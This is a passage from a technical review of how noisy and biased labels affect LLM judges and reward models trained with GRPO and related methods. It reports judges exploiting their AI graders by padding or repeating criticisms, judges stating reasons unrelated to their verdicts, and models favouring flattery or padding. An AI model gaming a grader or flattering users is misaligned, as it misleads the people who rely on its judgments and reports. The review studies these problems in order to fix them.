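J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that ignores correctness. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, noise multiplies the average update by J. Rad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of GRPO without a drift penalty, that the share of wrong answers falls towards 0 if J is positive and rises towards 1 if J is negative. A small positive J slows learning but leads to the same end point.

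One study tested tolerance to noise by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 programming problems with artificial errors in the rewards. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| J | Correct programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | Test problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
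| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The large drop below J = 0 supports the predicted threshold. The claim about the end point is still untested, because training stopped after two passes through the data, while the noisy runs were still behind. That claim also assumes training without a drift penalty. Rad and colleagues find that training with the penalty settles at a compromise between the reward and the starting model, which fits the proof by El Mansouri and colleagues that noise lowers the final accuracy when there is a penalty.

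The experiment drew a new random error for each rollout, whereas a wrong label in a dataset affects the whole group.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If developers know how often a checker makes mistakes, they can adjust the reward. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r with

(r − ρ⁺) / J

where ρ⁺ is the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward. On average, this restores 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. To estimate ρ⁺ and J, they set aside 20% of the training problems, corrupted half of the known correct answers and counted the checker's mistakes.

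They applied this to three existing reward models, turning each model's scores into pass or fail. The estimated rates varied widely:

| Reward model | Wrong answers rewarded | Correct answers not rewarded | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM (mathematics) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (mathematics) | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (programming) | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

With the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 2.3 to 6.7 points. A small Llama model improved the most, from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

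This version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the −ρ⁺ in the formula and leaves only the division by J. With AceMath, that makes every advantage 1.7 times as large. The correction therefore doesn't change which rollouts training favours, but it gives the reward more weight relative to the drift penalty. (Standard GRPO would cancel the division as well, so there the researchers also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of its noise-free value.) In El Mansouri and colleagues' tests with artificial noise, a corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, while the same model trained on noise-free rewards reached only 65.7%. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, meaning that it helps the model generalise. A simpler explanation may be that the correction made the advantages larger, and the noise-free run would have benefited from the same increase.

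Zhu and Kang object that such corrections assume errors occur at random and at a known rate, whereas real errors depend on the question. They tested five modified algorithms, including a related correction called policy gradient with forward correction, which they gave the true error rates. With 50% wrong answers, none of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every mathematics test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below models trained on correct answers. On the database questions, models trained with the algorithmic corrections scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on the corrected examples.

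They did not test the method of El Mansouri and colleagues, but the objection very likely applies to it, because a single multiplier can't correct a wrong stored answer and instead pushes the model harder towards it. For a judge whose training labels are wrong 40% of the time, the multiplier would be 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 for correct and wrong labels alike. Estimating the error rates would also require pairs with known correct labels, which nobody can supply for contested pairs.

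### Wrong answers the model can and can't reach

A wrong label misleads the model only if some rollout produces that answer. Yang and colleagues therefore call a wrong label "active" if the model has any chance of producing it and "inactive" if it has none. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems with each kind, using wrong answers from the model's current rollouts as active labels and strings the model was unlikely to write as inactive ones. The model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests before training.

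| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active | Active, with label refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Scores were lower with active labels than with inactive ones at every noise level, though the difference in the middle rows is less than two points. The difference was larger on three tests of science and general knowledge, where the average at 50% noise was 49.1% with active labels and 57.2% with inactive ones. The scores in the last column rise and fall as noise increases, so chance probably accounts for a few points in any one cell.

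That column shows a repair called online label refinement. After an initial phase of ordinary training, the method replaces a problem's stored label with the most common answer among its rollouts, provided that answer has been becoming more common over time and was also the most common one in earlier rounds. In a run with 50% active noise, more than 90% of the answers that met both conditions were correct.

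This probably works because correct solutions to a mathematics problem all end in the same answer, while mistakes end in many different ones. When a judge compares two responses, its mistakes all end in the same verdict, so agreement among its rollouts is weaker evidence. If the judge had a bias towards long responses, refinement could overwrite the labels that contradict that bias. On contested pairs, it would replace people's votes with the judge's leaning.

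### Why two verdicts may make noise worse

The results in mathematics may understate how much wrong labels harm judges. This is an inference from how the rewards work, and none of these studies tested it.

Because the judge has only two verdicts to choose from, practically every wrong preference label is active, meaning that the judge's rollouts can match it. How often a wrong label takes effect depends on how certain the judge is, and only a judge that is almost certain of the right response has much protection. If the judge names the wrong response in 30% of its rollouts, a group of eight has a 94% chance of containing at least one such rollout. At 10%, the chance is 57% on one visit to the pair and 92% over three visits if the judge doesn't change in between.

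The effect of each wrong label is also stronger. On a mathematics problem with a wrong stored answer, the correct answer earns nothing, but neither do most wrong ones. If 30% of the model's wrong answers match the stored one, J for that problem is −0.3. With two verdicts, the wrong verdict always earns 1 and the right one always earns 0, so J is −1. Averaging over all the questions in a dataset gives a rough comparison:

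| Share of wrong labels | Average J in mathematics, if 30% of wrong answers match a wrong label | Average J for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 70% | 0.09 | −0.40 |

This matches the experiments. Qwen models could still learn when 70% of the stored answers were wrong, but training collapsed when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on half the questions. A wrong label on a pair of responses also inverts the reward, so theirs is the mathematics experiment that best applies to judges. Zhu and Kang criticise it for using random errors when real checkers follow fixed rules. That criticism is fair for mathematics, but a randomly chosen annotator's vote on a preference pair behaves much like a random inversion, at least the first time the judge sees the pair.

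Even this experiment may overestimate how much label noise a judge's training can tolerate. Inverting a mathematics reward encourages many different wrong answers, which have little in common. A wrong preference label instead rewards the judge for choosing one particular response, and the judge can easily generalise from features of that response, such as its length.

### Noise in preference data

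Tests with actual preference labels have mostly used scalar reward models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained one on HelpSteer2's graded labels, which run from −3 (first response significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). The model did as well with 25% of the labels replaced by random ones as with the original labels, and it still learned something useful when half were replaced.

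Replacing labels at random reverses fewer preferences than flipping the same percentage of votes. If the replacements were spread evenly over all seven grades, only three in seven would favour the other response, so 50% random labels would reverse about 21% of preferences. Shifting labels by one grade had almost no effect, even when applied to every label. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. The model learns from the data where one grade ends and the next begins, so it can adjust to a consistent shift.

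In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP.

Some flagged labels may be sincere minority votes, and the method may inflate some of the figures. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 examples in HH-RLHF, nearly twice its number of comparisons, which suggests that they judged each response separately. A good response that lost to an even better one would then look like a labeling mistake. Low figures don't prove agreement, since some datasets may include only averaged or filtered ratings.

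Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the model's predictions for similar texts and ignores a set share of the labels that fit worst. In tests with artificially flipped labels, the model's predictions explained 31% of the variation in HelpSteer's correct labels, compared with 9% after ordinary training. On PKU-SafeRLHF the figures were 77% and 64%. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. If most annotators share a bad habit, the method will ignore labels from the few who read carefully, because those labels will fit worst.

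Noise in a reward model may also matter less to the chat model trained with it. Lv and colleagues trained one chat model with each of three reward models, which matched 85%, 75% and 65% of held-out HelpSteer3 labels. GPT-4o preferred the first chat model's responses to the second's by a net margin of 4 percentage points, but the comparison used only 200 prompts, too few to distinguish that margin from chance. The third chat model was clearly worse.

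None of these studies corrupted preference labels while training a judge by reinforcement learning. A direct test would start with pairs on which many people had voted and nearly all agreed, so that the majority choice was known. One judge would train with some labels flipped at random, and another with the same number flipped by a rule, such as always favouring the longer response. Comparing one pass through the data with several would show how much of the damage comes from memorisation. If the theory is right, random flips at a moderate rate should do little harm in a single pass, while the second judge should learn to prefer longer responses wherever the rule had decided the labels.

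## Do trained judges reach the right verdict for good reasons?

A judge that can only answer A or B matches the label about half the time by guessing, and the label-matching reward then gives full reward even to worthless reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that this makes the reward much less suitable for judges than for mathematics. Developers of mathematics datasets often delete multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to produce the answer itself, but a comparison of two responses can't be rewritten that way.

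Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give a formula for how often a rollout earns the reward:

chance of reward = s + (1 − s)·g

Here s is the chance that the model reaches the right answer by reasoning, and g is the chance that it gets the right answer some other way when its reasoning fails. For a judge, g is about one half. A judge that reasons soundly in 60% of its rollouts would match 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the labels, and a quarter of those matches would be luck. For a judge with accuracy a, the share of matches due to luck would be (1 − a)/a, which is 43% at an accuracy of 70%.

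This assumes that sound reasoning always leads to the recorded label, which isn't true of contested pairs. On a pair where everyone agrees, sound reasoning earns 0.5 more reward on average than a coin toss. On the bedtime stories, where 60% of parents prefer the funny one, it earns only 0.1 more. Contested labels therefore also weaken the incentive to reason well.

### Correcting GRPO for lucky guesses

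GRPO gives its largest positive advantage to a rare success. On an open-ended mathematics problem, a rare success probably contains a rare good derivation. If there are only a few possible answers, it may just be a lucky guess. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang and colleagues use the title's term for the part of the advantage that comes from guessing. Their correction, SignBalance, replaces GRPO's advantages with

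+c for each matching rollout and −c·(n⁺/n⁻) for each of the others

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of matching and non-matching rollouts in the group, and c is a constant. A lone success now gets the same advantage as any other success.

With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, SignBalance raised the average score on eight mathematics tests from 34.2% to 36.6%. Scores rose most on multiple-choice tests such as AQuA (29.5% to 35.4%), but fell on the open-ended MATH-500 (56.6% to 53.6%). DAPO, an existing variant of GRPO, averaged 36.3%, so SignBalance adds little to what was already available. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO shrank to one point. On question answering with a search engine, SignBalance averaged 37.8%, against 36.4% for the best of six earlier methods.

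These experiments did not involve judges, and the SignBalance formula has a worrying side effect: when labels are contested, it can move a judge towards the less popular response. Suppose two of eight rollouts name the funny story and six name the tender one. A "funny" label pushes the judge towards the funny story with a total strength proportional to 2, and a "tender" label pushes it towards the tender story with a total strength proportional to 6. If 60% of labels are "funny", the average push towards the funny story is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, so training moves the judge towards the tender story, which is less popular. Under GRPO the two pushes have the same size, so the majority of labels decides the direction. With SignBalance, the judge moves away from the popular response whenever the share of its rollouts naming that response is below 1 − p, where p is the share of labels that favour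 it.

SignBalance also can't distinguish a lucky rollout from a well-reasoned one in the same group, because both get +c. Distinguishing them requires a reward that depends on the reasoning.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

The annotators of HelpSteer3 explained their choices in writing, which gives researchers something to compare a judge's reasons with. In their method, RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues have an AI model extract the core arguments from the judge's critique and from the human ones. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same response. Precision is the share of the judge's arguments that match a human one, and recall is the share of human arguments that the judge covers. The two combine into

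F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On HelpSteer3's validation pairs, a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge gave a flawed critique in 44% of the cases where its verdict matched the human label. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given the judges' accuracy on these pairs, the luck formula above predicts 54%, 24% and 22%, respectively. The formula is crude, but it suggests that guessing could account for many of these cases. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare.

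*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure, rationale consistency, which is the average share of the annotators' points that the judge also gives as reasons. For each pair, GPT-5 turns the annotators' comments into a checklist of three to seven specific points. The judge lists its five most important reasons, and another model matches them one to one with the checklist, giving partial credit for partial matches. Even the best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the checklist on average.

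Two models can reach the right verdict about equally often for very different reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar agreement with the human labels, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Both models picked the response that people preferred. o3's rationale was that the other response exceeded the limit and left out the game's name. o3-mini's rationale listed the winner's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading as strengths, without checking the length.

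*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures spurious correctness: among verdicts that match the label, the share whose reasons miss the decisive points in a reference rationale. Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference and then checks whether the judge's reasons agree with it. On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 59% for the 32-billion-parameter RRM judge and 40% for Qwen3-14B, a general model not specially trained as a judge. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 74.7% and 74.1%.

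### What label-only training does to the reasons

These comparisons don't show whether the training caused the poor reasons, since the models also differ in other ways. Both teams therefore trained judges with the label-matching reward and compared each with the model it started from. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on a separate set of creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge stops doing laborious checking because relying on easier cues earns nearly the same reward.

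Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in Qwen3-14B. Label-only training raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 fell from 45.8% to 44.6%, and accuracy didn't change. So label-only training can improve a judge's verdicts while making its reasons worse, but it doesn't always do so.

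### Rewards that depend on the reasons

All three teams repaired the reward by adding a score for the reasons. RM-NLHF uses a composite reward:

- R = −1 if the output breaks the required format
- R = 0 if the verdict differs from the label
- R = 1 + λ·C if the verdict equals the label

C is 1 if the critique's F1 score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. R-Align is stricter because it gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict matches the label and a grading model accepts the rationale, and 0 otherwise.

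The reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* is graded:

R = (average precision of the reasons) × (1 if the verdict equals the label, otherwise 0)

Average precision depends on the order of the reasons, so a judge scores higher by putting the important ones first. For each reason that matches the checklist, the program computes the share of matches among the reasons up to and including that one. It then adds these shares and divides the sum by the number of points on the checklist. If the checklist has four points and the judge gives three reasons, of which the first and third match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the second and third match instead, the score is (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29.

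A group of eight rollouts shows how these rewards change the training signal. Suppose six match the label, and the grader accepts the reasons of only three of those. GRPO would give these advantages, with λ at its maximum of 1:

| Reward | Verdict matches, reasons accepted (3) | Verdict matches, reasons rejected (3) | Verdict differs (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| RM-NLHF | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
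| R-Align | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

R-Align's experiments used PPO, an older algorithm, but R-Align's reward ranks the rollouts the same way. RM-NLHF slightly discourages a verdict that matches the label by luck, while R-Align gives it the same reward as a wrong verdict.

None of these rewards gives a judge credit for good reasons if it picks the response that the label rejected. Wang and colleagues tried rewarding the critique in RM-NLHF even when the verdict contradicted the label, and accuracy fell. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tried rewarding only the reasons, which also failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. This failure shows that a judge can state good reasons that have little to do with how it chooses.

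Few datasets contain human critiques. RM-NLHF had them for about 36,000 of its 164,000 training pairs and used a learned stand-in, called MetaRM, for the rest. MetaRM is a scalar model that reads the request, both responses and the judge's critique, and predicts the composite reward. Training minimizes its squared error on the pairs with human critiques. On the other pairs, a rollout that matches the label earns

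R′ = 1 + max(0, M − 1)

where M is MetaRM's prediction. The judge's writing changes during training, so the researchers kept updating MetaRM alongside it. In a test with human critiques for only half of HelpSteer3, the updated MetaRM did about as well as human critiques for all of it. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques, and the plain label reward to the others, did worse than using the label reward throughout.

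### Do better reasons make a better judge?

The rewards changed the judges' reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 rose from 25.1% before training to 37.2% with the rewards, but fell to 21.1% after label-only training. R-Align lowered the spurious correctness of Qwen3-14B to 29.2%.

Results on HelpSteer3 may be too favourable, however. After removing ties and multilingual pairs, Hong and colleagues found that about 918 of the remaining 1,553 validation pairs were exact copies of training pairs. A judge trained on HelpSteer3 may therefore be partly reproducing reasons from its training data. On the creative-writing set, which came from other annotators, rationale consistency was 25.3% after training with the combined reward, only slightly above the untrained model's 23.9%. Little of what the judge learned from the reward for reasons carried over to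 this set, although the reward did prevent most of the damage there.

Accuracy also improved. The combined reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* raised the average on two judging benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one. In RM-NLHF, the smaller judge's published scores on seven benchmarks average 63.4%, a gain of 1.9 points over the 61.6% from label-only training on the same data. The paper reports the average as 64.8%, which would make the gain 3.2 points.

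The most convincing result comes from programming, where tests can check the answer without relying on human opinion or an AI grader. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 77.1% of the problems in HumanEval+ with a single attempt. When the label-only judge chose one of eight attempts, the rate fell to 75.0%, which is worse than choosing at random. When the RM-NLHF judge chose, the rate rose to 86.0%.

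Lai and colleagues used judges to supply the reward for training a chat model. Training with the RRM judge made the chat model worse even as its reward kept rising, while training with Qwen3-14B, which had similar accuracy, improved it. With an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge, the chat model averaged 59.1% on eight benchmarks. Training the judge on labels alone raised this average only to 59.4%, while R-Align raised it to 61.7%.

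They also report that a judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 only weakly predicts the quality of the chat model trained with it, with a correlation of 0.37. The share of pairs on which the judge's verdict and reasons both pass has a correlation of 0.95. This contrast depends heavily on the RRM judge. Without it, the published scores for the remaining six judges give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure is still the better predictor, but six or seven judges are too few to show by how much.

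### Learning from a reason without grading it

Hong and colleagues use the annotators' reasons in a different way, called self-distillation. The same model plays two roles. As the student, it reads the request and the two responses and writes a judgement. As the teacher, it also has the annotator's one- or two-sentence reason. At each position in the student's text, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's:

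loss = average over positions of KL(student ‖ teacher)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Unlike in GRPO, each token gets its own correction.

The researchers then discard the 70% of positions where the annotator's reason makes the teacher most certain relative to the student. In one story-writing example of a position they keep, the student gave 83% probability to "originality" as its next criterion. The annotator had stressed details that a reader could verify, so the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as correctness and fidelity. Hong and colleagues think that the remaining positions teach a range of suitable criteria, while the discarded ones teach particular wording. Keeping the positions where the teacher was relatively most certain instead lowered the average benchmark score from 82.5% to 79.2%, which supports the choice of positions but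 doesn't prove the explanation.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, the method beat label-only reinforcement learning 80.5% to 74.1% on chat and 79.2% to 71.8% on factuality. It did worse on one of the two mathematics tests, 84.2% to 87.4%. This fits the idea that annotators' reasons help most when the hard part is choosing the criteria. However, the benchmarks scored only the verdicts, so they don't show whether the judge's written reasons became sounder.

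Self-distillation doesn't give zero reward for a good reason that the annotator left out. But the teacher depends on what the annotator wrote, so a one-sided reason can bias the student toward that side.

### Who decides which reasons are sound?

All three projects that reward reasons use another AI model to grade them, and the checks on these graders are small. For RM-NLHF, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand. Labels from GPT-5 mini, the grader used in training, matched theirs on 42 (85.7%). With so few critiques, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%.

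Even 85.7% may be less impressive than it sounds. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o mini whether each critique was correct, its answers matched their judgments only 27% of the time, far below chance. Possibly it labeled nearly every critique correct when about 73% were flawed. If so, a grader that rejected every critique would score 73%.

R-Align checked 53 rationales and found good agreement between Gemini 3 Pro and people, with an F1 score of 0.90. But the people were deciding whether a judge's rationale agreed with Gemini's reference, so the check doesn't test whether the reference was right. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the judges. On PPE-Preference, a set of human votes on chatbot answers, it matched fewer labels than most other models (62.7%) but had the lowest spurious correctness (1.6%). That low rate isn't surprising, since a model will tend to agree with reasons it wrote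 itself.

Judges also learned to exploit the graders. When RM-NLHF rewarded recall alone, the judge produced huge numbers of criticisms to cover anything the annotators might have said. Under the F1 reward, it eventually kept repeating the same criticism, until the researchers told the grader to score repetition as zero.

Some improvements follow directly from how the researchers built the reference checklists. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, one-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons after training with the combined reward. The instructions for making the checklists were to include only faults, so praise had almost no chance of being rewarded. The judge may have learned to compare more carefully, or just to phrase its reasons as complaints.

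### When several reasons are sound

One of RM-NLHF's examples of a flawed critique concerns a message to a friend who has lost a job. The judge liked a cheerful message because it might lift the friend's spirits, but the human critic called its positivity toxic. Either view could be reasonable, depending on the friend.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can support the same verdict. They consider this a minor problem in practice because strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely fail their test, which suggests to them that the logic is objective. But another AI model wrote the reference used in that test, so the result only shows agreement among AI models. When the reference was a checklist of points that people had made, the best models recovered only about 40% of it. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but agreement among models is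 weak evidence of agreement among people.

The references also leave out much of the disagreement among annotators. The checklists omit subjective remarks and points on which annotators contradict each other, and the creative-writing set excludes the 143 of its original 350 pairs on which annotators disagreed. For pairs that have only a label, R-Align tells Gemini which response won and asks it to explain why, using minor factors if there are no important ones. Gemini therefore argues for a conclusion it was given, as o3 did for RM-R1, and the judge has to reproduce that argument to earn its reward.

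Rewarding a judge for matching the annotators' reasons can penalize it for giving an additional good reason. Suppose the annotators give two decisive reasons. Under RM-NLHF, a judge that gives only one of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of one half, so its F1 score is 0.67 and it gets the bonus. If it adds an equally good reason that the annotators didn't give, its precision falls to one half and its F1 score to 0.5, so it loses the bonus.

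On contested pairs, then, this does repeat the original mistake one level up, and it can also make the verdict worse. Suppose 60% of parents prefer the funny story, but for three different reasons: 20% like the jokes, 20% the characters and 20% the short length. The other 40% all prefer the tender story because it calms a child before sleep. If each training record holds one parent's choice and reason, a judge that gives a single reason would earn these average rewards:

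| Verdict and reason | Label only | R-Align | RM-NLHF with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funny, because of the jokes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Tender, because it is calming | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

R-Align's reward would favour the less popular story, because the people who prefer that story agree on why they like it. RM-NLHF would favour the funny story unless λ reached 1, when the two stories would tie. Under R-Align, a judge could avoid the problem by listing all three reasons for the funny story, but the reward would then encourage it to list every reason a parent might give, without saying which matters most.

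A rationale usually mixes claims that anyone can check with a view about what matters. In the advertising example, a program can check whether a response exceeds 100 characters, but people can disagree about whether that fault is worse than leaving out the idea of playing in advance, as the winning response did. A reward could penalize false claims about the responses without requiring the judge to choose the same reasons as the annotator. That would discourage much of the careless reasoning that label-only training rewards, while still allowing that a parent who likes the jokes and one who likes the brevity could both be right.

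## Which habits of annotators do judges pick up?

Labels can depend on length because of a preference, as when a parent chooses the shorter bedtime story because it is short, or because of a habit, as when an annotator chooses the longer of two answers because it looks thorough, without reading to the end. A judge rewarded for matching the labels learns to follow them in either case.

### How a tendency becomes a rule

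Suppose a judge can't tell which of two answers is more accurate, and annotators chose the longer answer in 60% of such cases. The judge earns the most reward for matching labels by always picking the longer answer, so the annotators' tendency becomes a rule that it applies to every doubtful pair. More labels from the same annotators only strengthen the rule, because a habit they share doesn't average out.

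In a scalar reward model, the same habit becomes a bonus of about log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points for the longer answer. This matters little when the model compares two existing answers. But if the bonus grows with length, a chatbot trained to raise its score can keep doing so by writing longer answers.

J1's extra reward for choosing the same response in both orders doesn't help correct a preference for longer responses, since swapping their order doesn't change which one is longer.

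### Predicting labels from length alone

An early attempt to measure such regularities came from Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*. They asked how much a model can learn about the label from one feature of the responses, and measured it in bits:

usable information = H(label) − H(label, given the feature)

The model was T5-base, a small language model. H is its average log loss on new pairs, measured first without any input and then with the feature. A label equally likely to be A or B has one bit of uncertainty.

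The first dataset was SHP, which treats one Reddit comment as preferred to another if it got more votes despite being posted no earlier. The full text gave T5-base 0.117 bits of usable information about the label, and the difference in word count alone gave 0.066 bits, more than half as much. If the model were equally confident about every pair, it would predict about 70% of the labels correctly from the full text and 65% from the difference in word count. When the researchers repeated the shorter comment until both were equally long, the usable information fell to 0.031 bits. In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, length alone gave 0.037 bits, which would correspond to about 61% of labels under the same assumption.

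A larger model would probably rely less on length because it would learn more from the content. Longer comments may also win votes because they contain more information, and the test can't distinguish this from a preference for length itself.

Length differences between paired responses affected a model trained on the data. Zhang and colleagues removed pairs in which one response was more than twice as long as the other, which cut SHP from 199,000 pairs to 110,000. When they trained a chatbot on the remaining pairs with DPO, its average answer fell from 109 words to 57, while its accuracy on the test preferences fell by only 0.11 percentage points.

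### Adding one feature at a time

Longer responses usually also have more content. To separate the two, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that only one feature, such as length, changed. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the effects of rewriting for effects of the feature.

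Each of five features had 100 questions. Three people judged each pair and could call a tie. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four scalar reward models trained on the Skywork collection, which also supplied training pairs for RM-R1 and RRM.

| Feature added | Scalar reward models prefer it | People prefer it | Pairs on which all three people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
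| Length | 60% | 34% | 16% |
| List formatting | 90% | about 90% | 42% |
| Jargon | 48% | 21% | 32% |
| Flattery | less often than people | about 50% | 22% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | 57% |

The last column follows from the published agreement rates, which leave out ties and evenly split votes. The human percentages are based on 85 to 98 pairs per feature, so each could be off by about ten percentage points. The gaps for length and jargon are too large to be due to chance.

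In the length test, GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra text was mostly padding. The reward models usually accepted the padded answers, although people usually rejected them. A model that has learned to prefer longer answers from examples where the length came from useful detail will also reward padding.

Formatting had the strongest effect on the models, but people liked it just as much. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response had a list, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. The models' preference was stronger, yet their choices conflicted with people's on only about 15% of the test pairs. A strong preference for a feature therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned an artifact.

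Jargon shows the opposite pattern. The Skywork labels favoured the response with jargon 54.4% of the time, perhaps because technical terms often accompany expert content. When the responses differed only in wording, people mostly preferred plain language. The models' choices differed from people's on more than half of these pairs. Unrelated choices with the same overall rates would differ on about 49%, so the models apparently could not predict when people would accept jargon.

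The questions used to test for flattery expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the rewritten answer agreed more warmly. The scalar models chose the flattering answer less often than people did. Three general-purpose models prompted to act as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it 75% to 85% of the time. These three weren't trained as reward models on the Skywork labels, so their bias toward flattery must come from elsewhere in their training.

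The vague answers touched on many aspects of a research question without explaining any of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that such answers escape criticism because they make few claims that anyone could prove false. An annotator checking for mistakes would find none and might mistake broad coverage for thoroughness. The human judges for this feature were three of the researchers, who knew the subject but also the purpose of the test.

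The Skywork collection includes labels from AI models, so some of these habits may not have come from human annotators. None of the seven models in the study was a judge trained by reinforcement learning.

### Two groups of annotators

HelpSteer3-Preference lets us compare annotator groups. Scale AI managed the annotators for the dataset's three English subsets (general requests, science and code), and another company, Translated, managed those for the multilingual subset. Wang and colleagues trained one scalar reward model on the English labels and another on the multilingual labels, starting both from the same 70-billion-parameter model.

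They tested both on RM-Bench, in which every question has a correct response and a wrong one, each written in three styles: short, long, and long with headings, bold text and lists. The table shows how often each model chose the correct response.

| Correct response | Wrong response | English labels | Multilingual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Short | Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
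| Short | Long and formatted | 54.9% | 76.7% |
| Long | Long | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Long | Long and formatted | 75.8% | 79.8% |

The two models were almost equally accurate when the styles matched. Making only the wrong response longer lowered the English model's accuracy by 24.8 points and the multilingual model's by 6.4. The English model therefore chose long wrong answers much more often than the multilingual model did, although it could detect the same kinds of error in responses of equal length.

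The labels differ in the same direction. RM-Bench calls a comparison easy if the correct response has the advantage in style and hard if the wrong one does. Models trained on single subsets gave these results:

| Training labels | How much longer preferred responses were | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| General | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| Science | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
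| Code | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% |

The hard scores are not simple averages of the win rates in the first table, probably because the two measures weight subjects differently. The model trained on the subset with the largest length gap relied most on style, and the model trained on the subset with the smallest gap relied on it least. Formatting doesn't fit this pattern as well. Preferred responses had proportionally more extra headings and bold text in the multilingual subset than in any English one, yet formatting affected the multilingual model's judgments less.

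The annotators' instructions were that length should rarely affect the ranking, and that annotators who considered two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. Code was a partial exception, since annotators had to check whether programs contained enough explanatory comments. The English annotators may have developed the habit of favouring long answers despite these instructions, or the longer responses may have been better.

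The subsets differed in more than the companies that annotated them. The multilingual responses were in 13 other languages, and nearly a third of the responses were in Chinese, which uses far fewer characters for the same content. The multilingual responses were also shorter, and their prompts were older and possibly easier. More than half of the annotators for general requests and science were in the United States, compared with 6% of those for the multilingual subset. Translated's annotators gave milder ratings.

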